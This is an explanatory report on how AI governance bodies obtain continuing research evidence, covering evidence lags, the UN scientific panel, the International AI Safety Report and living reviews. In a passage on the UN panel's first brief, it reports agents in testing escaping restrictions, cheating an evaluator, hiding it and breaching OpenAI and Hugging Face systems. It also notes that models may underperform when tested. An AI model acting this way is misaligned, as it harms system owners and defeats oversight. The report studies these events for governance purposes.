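# How AI governance bodies obtain and use continuing research evidence

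## Why AI governance needs evidence that keeps arriving

AI governance is the work of making, enforcing and negotiating rules for artificial intelligence. Three kinds of public organisation do most of it. Legislatures write the statutes that set out which AI systems are covered, what duties fall on the companies that build or deploy them, and which authority will enforce those duties. Regulators apply the statutes to particular companies and products, issue guidance and impose fines. The EU AI Office, for example, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Intergovernmental forums bring states together to negotiate common definitions, voluntary commitments and, occasionally, treaties. One example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Any organisation that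 does one of these jobs is a governance body.

These bodies all work on a subject that changes while they deliberate, but they need different things from research. A legislature may leave a statute unchanged for years, so it needs findings likely to outlast the current models. A regulator deciding about one model needs measurements of that model. A forum needs findings that every delegation will accept, and most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly created in 2025.

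### From research to decision

Research evidence includes more than records of past harm. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods. These include theory and simulation, as well as tests of models and observation of their use.

Getting from a researcher's question to knowing whether a rule worked takes five steps: generating evidence, synthesizing it, reaching scientific consensus, using the evidence in a decision, and studying the decision's effects. More people work on generating evidence than on any other step. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Even so, Bommasani points out that there is still very little data on basic questions such as what people use general-purpose models for.

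Synthesis methodically gathers, appraises and combines existing studies into something an official can read. Thorough synthesis by experts is slow. The first International AI Safety Report, published in early 2025, took more than a hundred people many months. Consensus goes further, requiring general agreement among a field's experts based on evidence accumulated over time. A synthesis can exist without consensus, since its compilers may have to report that experts disagree. Bommasani's model for building consensus is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors meet repeatedly, argue towards agreement without voting, and express the remaining uncertainty on fixed scales of likelihood. A full IPCC assessment comes out about every five years. Writing before the UN panel existed, Bommasani found no established body doing this work for AI policy.

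Then an official has to use the finding, weighing it against cost, law and politics. How research arrives can affect what the official sees. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cite more research and more law than other commenters do in the public comments on AI policy that US federal agencies collect. Last, someone has to study what the decision changed. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding legislation to codes of ethics, but found little measurement of whether they work.

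The delays at each step add up. A body in a hurry can skip some steps. A regulator, for example, may act on a single test result without waiting for a synthesis. This saves months, but the regulator loses the check that other studies would have provided.

### The evidence dilemma

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN panel says policymakers face an evidence dilemma. They can make consequential decisions now, without enough scientific grounding, or wait for the evidence and risk being too late to intervene. The phrase predates the panel. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a longer version from the first international report, in which early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump suddenly. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described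 acting early as riskier, since policies based on limited evidence might be ineffective "or even harmful".

Besides the speed of AI development, the UN panel lists other obstacles to strong evidence, several of which would remain if development slowed down. Developers know far more about their systems than anyone outside, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. They also score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so those tests can no longer be used to tell a very capable model from a better one. Some models may detect that they are being tested and underperform. Because waiting does not by itself bring strong evidence, someone has to arrange to produce it.

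Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect certain risks. They note that calls for evidence-based policy served to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels, and they propose starting with rules that produce evidence. The tobacco comparison shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that any particular call is one. It also doesn't reduce the risk that early rules will do harm.

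The dilemma is more serious when a government can't undo its mistake. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download, nobody can recall them, as the UN panel notes. Evidence that arrives after the release comes too late for that model. Employment policy is easier to correct. The panel cites US data showing a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing effects near zero. It draws no clear conclusion about the labour market. A government that waits a year for better data can still change its training or benefits policy afterwards, although the delay will have harmed some workers.

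The dilemma as usually stated also assumes that a government decides once. If a government instead decides provisionally and revises the rule as findings come in, an early error does less harm. It can do this only if findings keep coming and concern AI as it is at the time.

### How far behind the evidence falls

The second condition often fails. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analysed 11,628 records on language models in medicine. For records that named a model, they measured the time between the release of the newest model named and the study's publication. The mean lag rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) looked at 40 studies across a wider range of fields and found a median lag of 281 days. The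 median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Iacono picked the 40 studies by hand for variety, so the medians describe only that collection.

The effect of an 18-month delay depends on how fast the technology advances. A common measure is the length of software task that an AI system can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. The UN panel cites a study in which this length doubled every four to seven months. If evidence is *a* months old and task length doubles every *d* months, task length has grown by a factor of 2^(*a*/*d*) since the evidence was current. With a doubling time of seven months, task length doubles about 2.6 times (18/7) in 18 months and grows about 6-fold. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles 4.5 times and grows about 23-fold. The same calculation for other ages of evidence gives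 the following.

| Age of the newest model at publication | Where the figure comes from | Growth since, doubling every 7 months | Growth since, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | Median preprint, Iacono | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 281 days | Median of all 40 studies, Iacono | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 395 days | Median journal article, Iacono | 3.6 times | 9.5 times |
| 18 months | Mean medical study, mid-2026, Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 6 times | 23 times |

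These ages are measured only up to publication. A regulator that read the average medical study on the day it came out would already be 18 months behind, and would be further behind by the time it made a decision.

The doubling time is uncertain. METR (2026), the research group that devised the yardstick, estimates it at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At 89 days, 18 months would hold about six doublings, a factor of around 70. But the 89-day estimate rests on the fewest models, and METR's estimate for the same period was 109 days before it changed its set of tasks, so the range of 6 to 23 is safer to use. Individual models fit that range reasonably well. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes, a factor of about five in nine months, though both estimates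 have wide margins of error.

A model that handles tasks six times as long is not six times as dangerous, because harm depends on who uses it, for what, and with which safeguards. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that AI agents do worse on messier work. The headline figure is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, which is far below the reliability most employers would want. Since May 2026, METR has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

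Some findings stay useful longer than others, and Iacono proposes a rough ordering. Scores, rankings and statements that AI can or cannot do something may be out of date after one major release. Patterns of error can persist even when the scores change. Findings about trust, learning, workflow and institutions often last longer, though they still depend partly on the model people were using. Iacono has not validated this ordering, but if it is roughly right, a legislature can use a three-year-old study of how hospital staff take up new software, while a regulator judging a model's hacking ability cannot rely on last year's score.

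Readers often cannot tell whether a finding about AI still applies. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models and estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text give the date of the test. The median paper tested a model well below the best one available at the time, and the gap is growing, although it was only a third as large among papers that state their test date. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies on newer models, and they caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". An old result may still hold, but an official who reads only the abstract cannot tell whether it needs checking.

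### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Evidence can be fresh and still go unused. An influential account of why comes from environmental policy: Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argued that research is more likely to affect action when its audience finds it credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. The team's earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), gives the definitions:

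- **Credibility** is whether an audience sees the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Officials can seldom check this themselves, so they go by who took part and which organisation stands behind the work.
- **Salience** is whether the information bears on a choice the audience actually faces, and arrives in time for it.
- **Legitimacy** is whether the audience believes that the process was fair and took account of its values and concerns.

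Strength in two of these qualities does not make up for a serious lack of the third. Cash and colleagues report that the parties to the UN biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because its questions held little interest for them. In the early IPCC, participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists took part. Raising one quality can also lower another. If officials help to frame the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. The 2003 article draws on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on crisis communication. Such case studies are good at showing how advice fails, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. These also came from fields such as water management, farming and fisheries, where the object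 of study changes more slowly than AI does.

Timeliness, rigour and political acceptance can still conflict. Suppose a health regulator must decide this year whether a general-purpose chatbot may advise patients on diagnosis. Preprints are the quickest source: in the records that Bin Tareaf and colleagues analysed, the median preprint evaluated a model only 3 months old. But preprints have not been peer reviewed, and a company that dislikes the result will point that out. A randomised trial, which assigns participants to groups by chance, would carry more weight with doctors. However, the median trial evaluated a model 21 months old, and 62% of the trials evaluated a model family that its developer had stopped updating. The regulator could end up with a rigorous answer about a product that patients no longer use. Political acceptance can also depend on where the evidence comes from. The records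 from Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa included no randomised, controlled or prospective studies, so a regulator there has good reason to ask whether the findings apply to its own patients. New local trials would help to answer that, but trials take one to two years from design to publication.

Part of this conflict may be avoidable. Among studies of models still under development, trials lagged no further behind than other designs. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trial evidence is old more because of the choice of model than the length of trials, and they suggest designing trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model. The comparison includes only 22 trials and may understate how far they lag. The method appears to assign a recent release date to any model family still receiving releases, so a trial of an early version can count as nearly current.

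Governments and researchers have tried several ways to keep evidence current and acceptable. International panels periodically assess the whole field, and rapid briefs and regularly updated reviews cover developments between assessments. The European Union has given a scientific panel legal powers, other governments run institutes that test models, and some laws require companies to report what they know. Researchers study the effects of existing rules, and review clauses require authorities to re-examine a rule by a set date. All of this depends on officials using the evidence they receive and on advisory bodies keeping their funding and independence.

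## International scientific assessments

Two groups of scientists now review AI research for governments about once a year. One is the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The other writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the UK's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both publish without asking any government to approve the text. Governments do approve reports from the equivalent bodies for climate change and biodiversity, and people still disagree about whether it was wise to drop that step for AI.

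### How the UN panel works

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed the panel in 2024, and governments agreed to it that September in the Global Digital Compact, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, instructs the panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel's job does not include testing models or running new experiments. It must present one summary report a year to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it may add thematic briefs, which are short assessments of a single issue. It announced the first brief on 21 September 2026 under the heading *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*.

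Anyone could apply for a seat on the UN panel through an open call that ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 people and submitted their names to the General Assembly as a single list. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Most work at universities, but the UN's *Panel Members* page also lists a journalist, a managing director at Russia's Sberbank and staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

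The resolution had passed by consensus, but the appointments went to a recorded vote. According to the UN record of the February 2026 meeting, the United States requested the vote and called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine objected to one member, whom Russia had nominated. Two US scientists serve on the panel despite their government's opposition.

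The panel first met on 3 March 2026. It elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs, because the resolution requires one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before releasing its preliminary report on 1 July. A fuller report will follow in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

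The resolution does not say how the panel should reach its decisions. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text to get the panel started. The co-chairs, with up to three vice-chairs, therefore have to write the panel's rules as well as apply them. On the day of the vote, the UK urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed.

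### What the mandate allows

The resolution asks for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary. The panel may tell governments what research has found and what remains unknown, and governments decide what to do. For instance, the panel can report that few people have measured whether AI rules work, but it can't recommend a licensing law.

This line is hard to hold in practice. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with voluntary commitments and standards. It also calls a UN-based platform a promising place for AI developers, states and scientists to talk. Both passages read rather like advice, and the second favours the UN, whose staff support the panel. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reported that the panel urged governments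 to strengthen cooperation and invest in expertise.

Military AI is outside the panel's mandate, and the exclusion grew wider as governments negotiated. The UN draft of June 2025 limited only the resolution to the non-military domain. The July draft extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final resolution kept that wording. The panel interprets it as excluding autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. It does assess whether AI helps non-state groups make such weapons. A general-purpose model that helps a terrorist group might also help an army, so some of the same experiments are relevant to both, but the panel can discuss only what they imply for non-state groups.

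The panel and its chairs have used the phrase "broad consensus" in two senses. Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, which is a claim about the research field. According to the disclaimer at the front of the report, the content represents a broad consensus among the panel's 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Those 40 people can agree on something that the wider field disputes. The report gives no threshold for either kind of consensus, so a reader can't tell whether 39 members or 25 supported a particular sentence.

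*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel's report smooths over disagreement, even though the panel describes its task as documenting disagreement as well as consensus. The paper calls on the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions and grade its confidence in each finding, as the IPCC does. Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of having one.

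### How the International AI Safety Report works

World leaders at Bletchley Park asked for an evidence base on the most advanced AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. The first full report came out in January 2025. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, about a year after planning for it began. Bengio chairs this report and co-chairs the UN panel.

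More than 30 people write the text, under two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then assemble a full draft and send it to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The company reviewers for 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers consider all the comments and adopt those they think appropriate.

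For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one adviser. The advisers give technical feedback but cannot block publication. China is among the 29 countries. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

The written rules on who controls the report's content have changed slightly. For the first report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair had the final decision on scope, choice of writers and wording. If the government nominees could not agree, the chair decided, and any nominee who still objected could have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under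 the chair's leadership, while the chair keeps ultimate responsibility. That wording does not specify who would prevail if the chair and the writers disagreed. Neither version lets a government change text that the chair and writers want to keep.

The second edition of the report covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable models, whereas the first also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. The UK still provides the secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the UK government (2025) has promised to continue until participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

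### The climate and biodiversity bodies

The usual models for both reports are the IPCC and its counterpart for nature, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). Oweke describes a similar division of labour in the two bodies. Governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. Experts assess the evidence, write the reports and guard the scientific conclusions. A plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure, including how authors prepare reports and what counts as a conflict of interest. The approval step is unusual. In the IPCC, governments go through the summary line by line, as Tucker and colleagues note.

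| | IPCC | IPBES | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments, with experts | Governments, with experts | The panel, within resolution 79/325 | The chair, under the 2024 rules |
| Who writes | Experts | Experts | The 40 members, with UN staff in support | A team of more than 30 under the chair |
| Who reviews drafts | Governments, among others | Governments, among others | The members; wider consultation comes after the preliminary report | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society |
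| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | Governments | The panel | The chair and the writing team |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | Three years | One year | About one year |

The cycle lengths for the IPCC and IPBES come from Oweke. Oweke's figure for the IPCC is longer than Bommasani's, which is about five years, but either is far too long for AI.

The two AI assessments also differ in outside review, as the review row shows, and this difference matters as much as government approval. The International AI Safety Report goes through several rounds of outside comment. The UN panel had no time for that in 2026. In describing how it wrote its preliminary report, the panel mentions only its own meetings and presents the report as a basis for consulting external experts later. Until then, the UN report's authority depends mainly on who the panel's members are.

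### Should governments approve the text?

The main argument for having governments approve a summary sentence by sentence is that they have then accepted it, and their delegates will find it awkward to dispute the findings in a later negotiation. Oweke adds that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments can produce findings that policymakers have no use for. Governments have made no comparable commitment to the UN panel's report, since the 117 that voted for its members have not agreed to any of its findings.

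Oweke recalls that, in the negotiations, the bloc of developing countries argued for a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and for a larger say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. An early draft, which the business organisation ICC (2025) quotes in its comments, had an Advisory Committee that would contribute to the work of an Expert Committee. The final resolution has neither committee. The panel's co-chairs may still update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, and the panel has also said that it is ready to take on tasks set by member states.

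The most obvious counterargument is that AI changes too quickly for long assessment cycles. If the length of software task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow 3- to 8-fold over an annual cycle and 35- to about 500-fold over a three-year cycle like that of IPBES. The trend may not last three years, so the larger figures are only illustrative, but an assessment that took that long would describe systems that few people still used.

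Approval only partly explains the long cycles. Oweke attributes them to the whole layered structure of the IPCC and IPBES, in which governments, government-appointed leadership bodies and experts each have a role. Dropping approval would not make a six-year process annual, and adding a short approval meeting to an annual report need not delay it by years. A more realistic danger is that the scientists would finish on time and then wait while governments argued, and Oweke reports that IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

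Candour seems to be the better argument for independence. According to the panel's preliminary report, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The panel also writes that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture. It is hard to imagine delegates from those two countries approving the second statement in a line-by-line review. Independence from governments does not guarantee candour, however. The need for broad consensus among the panel's 40 members can also weaken a text, and Tucker and colleagues suspect that this happened to some extent.

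A long process with heavy government involvement doesn't prevent mistakes either. The IPCC says in a paper on its principles that journalists found errors in its Fourth Assessment Report. After an outside review, the IPCC changed how it prepared reports, evaluated uncertainty and dealt with errors. It could do so because it had written procedures to amend. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues could not find a published method for how the UN's AI panel reaches conclusions. Without one, an outsider who spots an error can't easily tell which step failed.

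The United States rejected the UN panel as constituted and stayed out of the second International AI Safety Report, although neither would have required it to accept any finding. Supporters of government approval could say that a government with no control over a text has little reason to stand behind it. But a government this hostile could also have used an approval vote to block the text or remove its substance. For an annual report, that risk seems worse than weak government support, because a blocked report leaves every other country with nothing. The 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report suggest a reasonable compromise, in which government nominees can comment on drafts and have their dissent printed but have no veto. This gives governments less ownership than the IPCC does, and it isn't clear from the design alone whether they have enough to use the findings.

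### Other designs

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, proposed splitting the international scientific assessment of AI between two reports. The UN would use its political legitimacy to lead a broad report, and independent scientists would write a narrower one on the risks of the most advanced AI. A broad assessment that every region regards as its own will probably be slower and more cautious. Separating the two would let a small expert team move faster, because it wouldn't also have to represent the world.

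Something close to this plan now exists, since the UN panel covers opportunities as well as risks and the International AI Safety Report has narrowed its scope to fit. But the two assessments are less separate than the plan implies. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites the report, including for its account of the evidence dilemma. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two assessments as two independent confirmations.

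*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, proposes keeping a political stage within a single UN panel. An Advisory Council could amend the wording of a report if two thirds of its members agreed. The council would then approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and by two thirds if not, with provision for notes of dissent. The researchers acknowledge that voting might depart from the practice of scientific panels such as the IPCC. They defend it on the grounds that an AI panel will cover a wider range of issues than any traditional scientific panel, and that the General Assembly already decides its most important questions by two thirds.

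This would stop one or two governments from holding up a report, its main advantage over consensus. But a large enough majority could also rewrite a scientific finding, so the council's membership would matter a great deal. If all 193 UN member states sat on it, the bloc of 134 developing countries that Oweke represented would hold just over two thirds of the votes. Countries in a bloc that size rarely agree on everything, but its share of the votes helps to explain why richer countries might resist such a body. A smaller council would divide the votes differently, but countries would argue over who gets a seat.

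Bommasani proposes instead that NeurIPS, the AI research conference, use its standing among researchers to form scientific consensus on AI policy questions, beginning with small pilots. The conference can consult far more of the field than a 40-member panel can, and it needs no General Assembly vote to begin. Bommasani also rejects the worry that AI researchers disagree too much to reach any consensus.

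The weakness is legitimacy, because governments would have no formal role and a ministry in a country with few researchers at NeurIPS would have little reason to regard the result as its own. The conference also lacks expertise on some questions. Its members can judge whether a safety test measures what it is meant to measure, but most experts on jobs or child development go to other conferences. The conference and the UN panel could complement each other. A NeurIPS consensus statement on a technical question would give the panel firmer evidence of what the field believes than its own members' judgement.

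### The risk of a premature orthodoxy

One objection to all these designs is that an "IPCC for AI" would turn the opinions of a few prominent people into the official position before there was enough evidence to judge them. Climate scientists shared a physical theory of warming long before the IPCC existed, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what future systems will do and still disagree about how to measure what present ones can do. The objection gets stronger the more successful an assessment is, because governments would write those opinions into policy, funders would follow, and researchers who disagreed would have to argue against a UN document as well as their colleagues.

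Tucker and colleagues argue that the UN panel gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk much more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that these priorities mirror the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. The panel hasn't explained how it chose and ranked its topics, they say, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership. They do not doubt the members' integrity. They also object that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers often assess their own systems.

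Defenders of assessments can reply that a consensus report can leave questions open. The preliminary report lists seven areas in which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and whether AI rules work. Telling governments that nobody knows the answer is useful, and it protects them from lobbyists who claim to know. Because the panel reports every year, it can also correct itself much sooner than the IPCC could. Bengio rightly said that scientists should separate what they know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, September 2026).

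Without an international assessment, officials would still need an account of the science, and many would get it from AI companies or from whichever experts they happened to meet. Those accounts would not be neutral either. They would come without a list of gaps in the evidence, and nobody would have to record dissent.

That reply works well for claims in the text if the panel marks which are contested, which it did unevenly in 2026. The reply works less well for the choice of topics. A member who disputes a finding can ask for a footnote, but an official who reads two pages on one risk and a paragraph on another will tend to assume that the first is more dangerous. The panel could reduce that problem by publishing its reasons for including and ranking topics, as Tucker and colleagues ask, and this would not slow the annual report much.

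## Rapid briefs and continuously updated reviews

Parts of an annual report on AI go out of date long before the next one appears, so the two international assessment teams also publish shorter documents in between. In a rapid brief, a team picks one event or a few developments and writes up what it knows within weeks or months. Medicine also uses the living review, in which a team keeps searching for new studies on one question and revises its answer under rules it published at the start. A living review takes more work than a brief, but it is harder to slant because the team can't pick only the studies that suit it.

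### Updates to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report team issued two "key updates" between its full reports of January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in *First Key Update* that one publication a year is not enough because the field can change significantly within months, and sometimes weeks.

The October 2025 update covered what AI could do and what that meant for risk. Developers had begun training models to work through problems in steps before answering, and test scores had risen sharply. The best models correctly answered about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. The update also covered biological and cyber risks, jobs, and laboratory evidence that some models recognise when they are being tested. It warned that scores may overstate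 what models can do, citing signs that models had memorised problems from a popular coding test.

The November update, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered what developers and governments were doing about the risks. It reported that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than double the number at the start of the year. Safeguards remained weak, and skilled attackers who had ten attempts still got past them about half the time.

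Both updates had a lighter review than a full report. As with the full report, the Expert Advisory Panel gave only technical feedback. The credits list 18 writers for the October update and 13 for the November update, along with a handful of outside commenters. They don't list a review by companies and civil society groups like the one for the 2026 report.

Readers waited nine months for the first update, then got the second a month later and the next full report three months after that. Some of the numbers also soon went out of date. The October update reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. METR later estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released that November. Officials relying on the October update would still have understood the trend, but not known the current figure.

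### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no schedule for its thematic briefs. According to the UN, it may write one on any issue of concern when it thinks this necessary. It published its first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief examines a single incident involving AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

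Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July (Monroy, 2026, *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*) and published a technical report on 26 August. The panel's brief came out 67 days after the first disclosure and 26 days after the technical report, which is fast for a 40-person body whose members have other jobs.

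The interval is longer if it is measured from late May. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI saw its models escaping their test environment then and let the evaluation run. The first public disclosure came about seven weeks later. Quicker disclosure by the company could have shortened that delay, but a quicker panel could not.

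The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version". It will post later versions at the same link and list the earlier ones below, so readers can see which text they are citing. World leaders were gathering in New York that week, and publishing before editing made the brief available to their delegations. But many of those readers will never go back for a corrected version.

The brief separates its account of the incident from its discussion of what might follow. For the account, the panel drew on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR. It then considered how the same mechanisms could lead to worse outcomes with more capable agents. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might occur,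 and it doesn't take that uncertainty as a sign that control will hold. The panel offers options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but makes no recommendations.

The press release is less careful than the brief. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, identifies overlooked basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson, which one well-documented incident can support. It then states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". This claim covers the whole field and needs much more support than one case, even combined with the wider research that the panel cites. An official who reads only the release will miss many of the distinctions that the brief maintains.

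A thematic brief also has no legal force, whereas the EU's scientific panel can send formal warnings to the EU AI Office. A brief on one incident can't show how often such incidents happen, and the panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to spot every emerging pattern. That requires collecting all the evidence on a question and adding new evidence as it appears.

### How a living review works

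*Living Systematic Reviews*, the 2014 paper that set out the method, describes an online summary of health research that reviewers update as new studies appear. This replaces the burst of intense work that an ordinary systematic review needs every few years with moderate, continuous work. Many questions about AI meet the three conditions for starting a living review given in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023): the question matters to decision-makers, the evidence is changing quickly, and certainty is low.

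Heron and colleagues ran a living review themselves, on how many people infected with the COVID-19 virus never develop symptoms. They began with a protocol, a public plan that states the question and the kinds of study the review will include. A protocol should also cover how often to update the review and when to stop. Publishing it makes it harder for a team to change the rules quietly after seeing the results. Heron and colleagues posted their protocol on 1 April 2020 and had reached a seventh version by July 2022. A team can narrow its question later, but widening it means changing the original search.

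The search then runs repeatedly. Every week, a script checked a database and brought in 100 to 200 new records. The five searches between March 2020 and July 2021 produced 89, 230, 688, 4,213 and 3,018 records for people to screen.

Inclusion rules determine which of these records stay. The team accepted only studies that recorded people's symptoms at the beginning and end of follow-up, and later dropped small studies of single families. It accepted preprints, but checked at each update whether a journal had since published them and whether the data had changed. The latest version included 146 studies. A review on AI would need a further rule about which models count. Requiring the date of the test, the obvious rule, would exclude most of the literature, because Gringras and Salahshoor found that most papers don't give it.

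An update trigger determines when the team publishes a new version. It can be a fixed date or the arrival of evidence that is likely to change the conclusion. Under the protocol in *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, two investigators would add new trials every week, and a steering committee would judge when there was enough to publish. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews* lists a numerical trigger, which counts a review as out of date once new data change the estimated effect by half or more. It calls this cut-off arbitrary. The release of a major AI model could also be a trigger, since it can make a conclusion obsolete before anyone has published a study of the model.

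Each version needs a date and a note of what changed. Heron and colleagues issued six versions of their review, four as preprints and two in peer-reviewed journals. The note matters because many updates revise only part of a review. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* counted 279 publications from 76 living reviews, of which half were partial updates and 16% were full updates.

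Finally, the team should retire the review when the question no longer matters, the answer is settled or nobody can keep updating it. Teams rarely announce that they have retired a review. Heron and colleagues found 97 living reviews on COVID-19, and no review team had clearly stated that its review had ended.

### Most COVID-19 reviews fell behind

Of those 97 reviews, only 34 had been updated by November 2022. Seven of the nine reviews first published in the first half of 2020 had been updated, compared with seven of the 22 from the first half of 2021. Some of the reviews covered the same topics, with four on the accuracy of rapid antigen tests and four on how well vaccines worked.

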